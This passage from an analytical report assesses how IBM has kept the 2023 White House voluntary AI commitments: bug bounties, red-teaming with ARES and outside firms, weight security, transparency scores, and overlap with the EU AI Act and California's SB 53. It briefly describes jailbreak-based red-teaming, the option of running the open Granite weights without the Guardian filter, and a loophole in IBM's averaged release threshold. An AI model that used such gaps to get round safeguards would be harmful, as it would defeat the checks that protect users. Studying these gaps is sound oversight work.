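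Journalists' assessments covered the first round of signatories, which did not include IBM, so they are poor evidence about the company. For MIT Technology Review's one-year assessment in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä contacted only the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The University of Michigan School of Information quoted its lecturer Merve Hickok as saying that the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which also reviewed the July 2023 pledge, called adherence "patchy".

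### What the researchers would change

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges, and IBM's scores illustrate the need for each. One is that commitments should be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The promise to protect children states neither, so the researchers looked for things like partnerships with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, which the White House text never mentions. A business software supplier such as IBM could not have guessed in 2023 that researchers would judge it this way.

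The researchers also want commitments tailored to particular companies, or to their roles in making and distributing AI. For a company that publishes its weights, a better security promise might have covered access before release and the tests a model must pass before the company gives up control of it. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse partly did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they run.

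Their last recommendation, public verification, includes the six-month reports on compliance. IBM's would have been due in March 2024. It could have described the red-teaming that the researchers had to piece together from other documents. It could also have shown what IBM changed because of the pledge, which the scores cannot show. For example, IBM's documentation for Granite 3.0 earned most of its points on public reporting, but a company that wants developers to adopt an open model has good commercial reasons to document it anyway.

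## What has IBM done since the scoring, and is the pledge still in force?

IBM has since set up a bug bounty, which would probably earn it a point on one of the three commitments where it scored zero. It has also disclosed more about the other two, red-teaming and the security of model weights. Much of the new evidence comes from a questionnaire that IBM answered in 2025 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking of AI developers by researchers at Stanford and other universities. This evidence is IBM's own account, as was the evidence used in the original scoring.

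### The three zeros

IBM hired HackerOne in 2025 to run a bounty for its Granite models, with up to $100,000 in payouts over the first year. According to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, HackerOne invites researchers to jailbreak the models, or bypass their safeguards. IBM then uses the attacks to generate training data for later versions.

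This should meet the indicator for establishing a bounty, since Wang and colleagues gave that point to Anthropic for an invitation-only programme and to Inflection for a closed pilot. It would not meet the indicator for adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme, because IBM has no general one. Anyone can report a security flaw to IBM through HackerOne, but IBM offers public credit for these reports, not money. On 26 September 2025 IBM amended its policy on these reports to add that some teams "may set up limited awards programs for special purposes". Meeting either indicator is enough, so IBM now appears to be keeping this promise, about two years after making it.

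The bounty has a significant gap because it does not reward attacks on Granite running without Granite Guardian, a companion model that screens prompts and answers. IBM Research says that businesses are supposed to deploy the two together, and that there is little use in finding attacks Guardian already stops. That makes sense for IBM's customers, but Granite's weights are public, so someone with bad intentions can run the model without Guardian.

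IBM has also said more about its outside red-teamers. It pays two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to test "select" Granite models before release. Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco, uses an automated tool, while HiddenLayer tested Granite's vision model by hand. Both send their results to IBM, which says it has no control over them.

These details partly answer Wang and colleagues' objection to IBM's external red-teaming. But IBM promised a "detailed" regime for every major release within scope, and two names and a few words on method hardly amount to that. The indicator could be scored either way.

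IBM's own staff start red-teaming early versions of a model during training, and the company tests the model again before launch. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* adds that ARES, the company's open-source red-teaming software, attacks the language models. Some attacks are single prompts, and others run over several turns and adapt to the model's answers.

IBM's weak point is still the range of risks it covers. It listed seven that it considers when developing and evaluating Granite: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. "Harmful information" might include help with weapons, but IBM does not name biological or chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication or the use of tools. On this evidence, IBM would still miss the indicator for covering every risk on the White House's list. It would probably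 also miss the indicator for internal red-teaming, which requires work on national security as well.

The relevance qualifier in the September text may excuse some of these omissions, but probably not the one on tools, since IBM tags its *granite-4.2-30b* model for tool calling. IBM can rely less on that qualifier as it builds its models to act more on other systems.

IBM disclosed a rule that a model must average at least 0.8 across the seven risks in AttaQ, IBM's public set of attack prompts, before it can be released. Higher scores are safer, and Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each risk. The rule does constrain releases, but because it uses an average, a model could score 0.9 on six risks and 0.2 on the seventh and still pass.

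IBM now describes how it protects the weights of its own models. It trains Granite on an internal supercomputer with access controls, then keeps the finished model in a controlled internal store until publication. This would probably meet the indicator for cybersecurity. It might also meet the one for limiting staff access, although IBM does not say who has access or why. IBM mentions no programme for detecting insider threats, so that indicator remains unmet. It also gives the weights to launch partners about a week before release, which further shortens the period of secrecy.

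IBM cryptographically signs its Granite models so that anyone who downloads them can check that the files came from IBM and have not been altered. IBM calls the feature experimental. Signing does not prevent the theft of unreleased weights, so it meets none of the three security indicators.

### Certification, staffing and watermarks

In 2025 IBM also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification* that the auditor, Schellman, finished in under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. The certificate covers the management system for Granite language models. The auditor checks that a company has suitable policies and follows them, which is useful but does not establish that a particular model is safe. None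 of the 30 indicators requires this certification.

IBM now has a reasonable claim to the point it missed for empowering a trust and safety team. IBM says the team under its model safety director makes up 26% of the people who build Granite, and the AttaQ rule gives safety results some influence on releases. However, trust and safety teams usually also handle abuse by users.

IBM still seems likely to keep the four points it received by default for watermarking. Newer Granite models accept speech and images, but IBM describes them as tools for transcription and understanding that produce text. The collections listed beside IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* in December 2026 include speech and vision models, but none named for generating speech or images. If IBM released a flagship model that generated either, it would have to earn those four points.

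### First place for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The thirteen companies averaged about 41, and IBM was the only one to disclose information on six of the indicators. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators on how a developer builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. IBM disclosed, for example, that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million to build and that the final training run used an estimated 2.1 million litres of water. IBM lost points for not measuring how much its training data overlapped with its test questions and for not naming its largest business users.

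This is an impressive result, but much of it has little to do with the pledge. IBM never promised the White House that it would publish its water use. More importantly, a company can earn many of the points by admitting that it does not do something. For instance, a developer can earn a point on bug bounties by disclosing that it has none, and another on theft of model weights by disclosing that it takes no measures against it. A candid company could therefore do well on the index while breaking several of the commitments.

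Selling mainly to businesses also helps IBM's score. It received points for explaining that it has no data on how customers use Granite, which is harder for a company that runs a popular chatbot to say. Effort matters too. IBM was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report.

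OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but fell into the index's middle group, which averaged 36. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both projects, so the difference comes mostly from what each one measured. The index is still useful for judging the pledge because it led IBM to publish details that the earlier researchers had looked for and not found. But some of those details are old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as the model scored, while IBM's figures for safety and computing power mostly describe Granite 3.0.

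### Has the law replaced the pledge?

The commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Several governments have since acted on those issues, but mostly for models much larger than IBM's. These governments measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which IBM estimates at 5.66 × 10²³ for Granite 3.0 8B.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first measure that could have ended the pledge. It overlapped closely with the pledge by requiring developers to report their red-teaming results and their measures for protecting model weights to the government. But the general threshold for these reports was 10²⁶ training operations, about 177 times what IBM used. The White House also accepted Apple's signature in July 2024, so it evidently did not think the order had ended the pledge.

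President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies' pledge was separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues wrote that the commitments "were not undone". Neither IBM nor the Trump administration seems to have announced that the pledge has lapsed. In its answers for the transparency index, IBM referred to its "commitment to external red teaming", but that phrase does not mention the White House and could refer to a later promise.

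The European Union's AI Act is a stronger candidate because it is binding law and applies to Granite. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate and adversarially test them, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties match much of the pledge, but the law presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, though Granite would be an odd choice.

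IBM's newer models are larger than Granite 3.0 8B, but they are probably still below that line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one). For Granite 3.0 8B, which IBM trained on 12 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.8 × 10²³ operations, close to IBM's own estimate. A 30-billion-parameter model such as the largest Granite 4.2 would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

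The Act requires less of open models below the threshold. IBM must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, but it is probably exempt from much of the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare. The White House pledge covers neither copyright nor training data, and the parts of these rules that do overlap with the pledge mostly do not bind IBM. The Act's separate requirement to mark AI-generated content overlaps with the watermarking promise and goes further by including text.

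California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, leads to a similar result. Developers of the largest models must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. IBM's revenue is far above that threshold, but the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also does not cover bias, watermarking or bug bounties.

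Congress had passed no general law on foundation models by early December 2026. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, one of the many harms the pledge was meant to address. Trump's narrowed order of June 2026 does not make up for the lack of a general law.

The better reading of the clause is that the pledge still stands for IBM. The clause could also be read to require only that a law on the same issues exist, whether or not it applies to a given signatory. On that reading, the EU Act and SB 53 together come fairly close to ending the pledge. But IBM would then be free of its promise to red-team Granite because of laws that do not require anyone to red-team Granite, which would defeat the purpose of a pledge meant to fill the gap until regulation arrived.

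### The promises IBM made afterwards

IBM has signed at least three further sets of AI commitments that overlap with this one. In May 2024 it was among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These went beyond the White House text because each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies were to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

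IBM has probably not published such a framework. Its online trust centre lists a "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework", which IBM describes as principles for developing and deploying new technologies, but general principles would not be enough without thresholds for severe risks. The AttaQ rule is closer in form because it sets a number and a consequence, but it covers everyday harms such as explicit content and discrimination. It also only delays a release until the score improves, whereas the Seoul text includes the possibility of abandoning a model.

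IBM has a partial defence, because the Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, and Granite does not. With little effort, IBM could have published a short framework saying so and explaining what would change its mind. Outsiders would then have known whether IBM had considered weapons and cyberattacks and judged them irrelevant, or had not tested for them.

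In September 2024 IBM joined the EU AI Pact, which suited it better than the White House commitments. Signatories agreed to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify which of their systems the AI Act would probably class as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. The focus on high-risk systems fitted the "precision regulation" that IBM supports. The pact was also voluntary, and it added little on testing powerful models.

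IBM also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing is optional, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so failing to follow it could have legal consequences. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter most resembles the White House and Seoul promises, with duties on risk assessment and protecting model weights, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. For Granite at its present size, IBM's signature therefore matters mainly for copyright and documentation.
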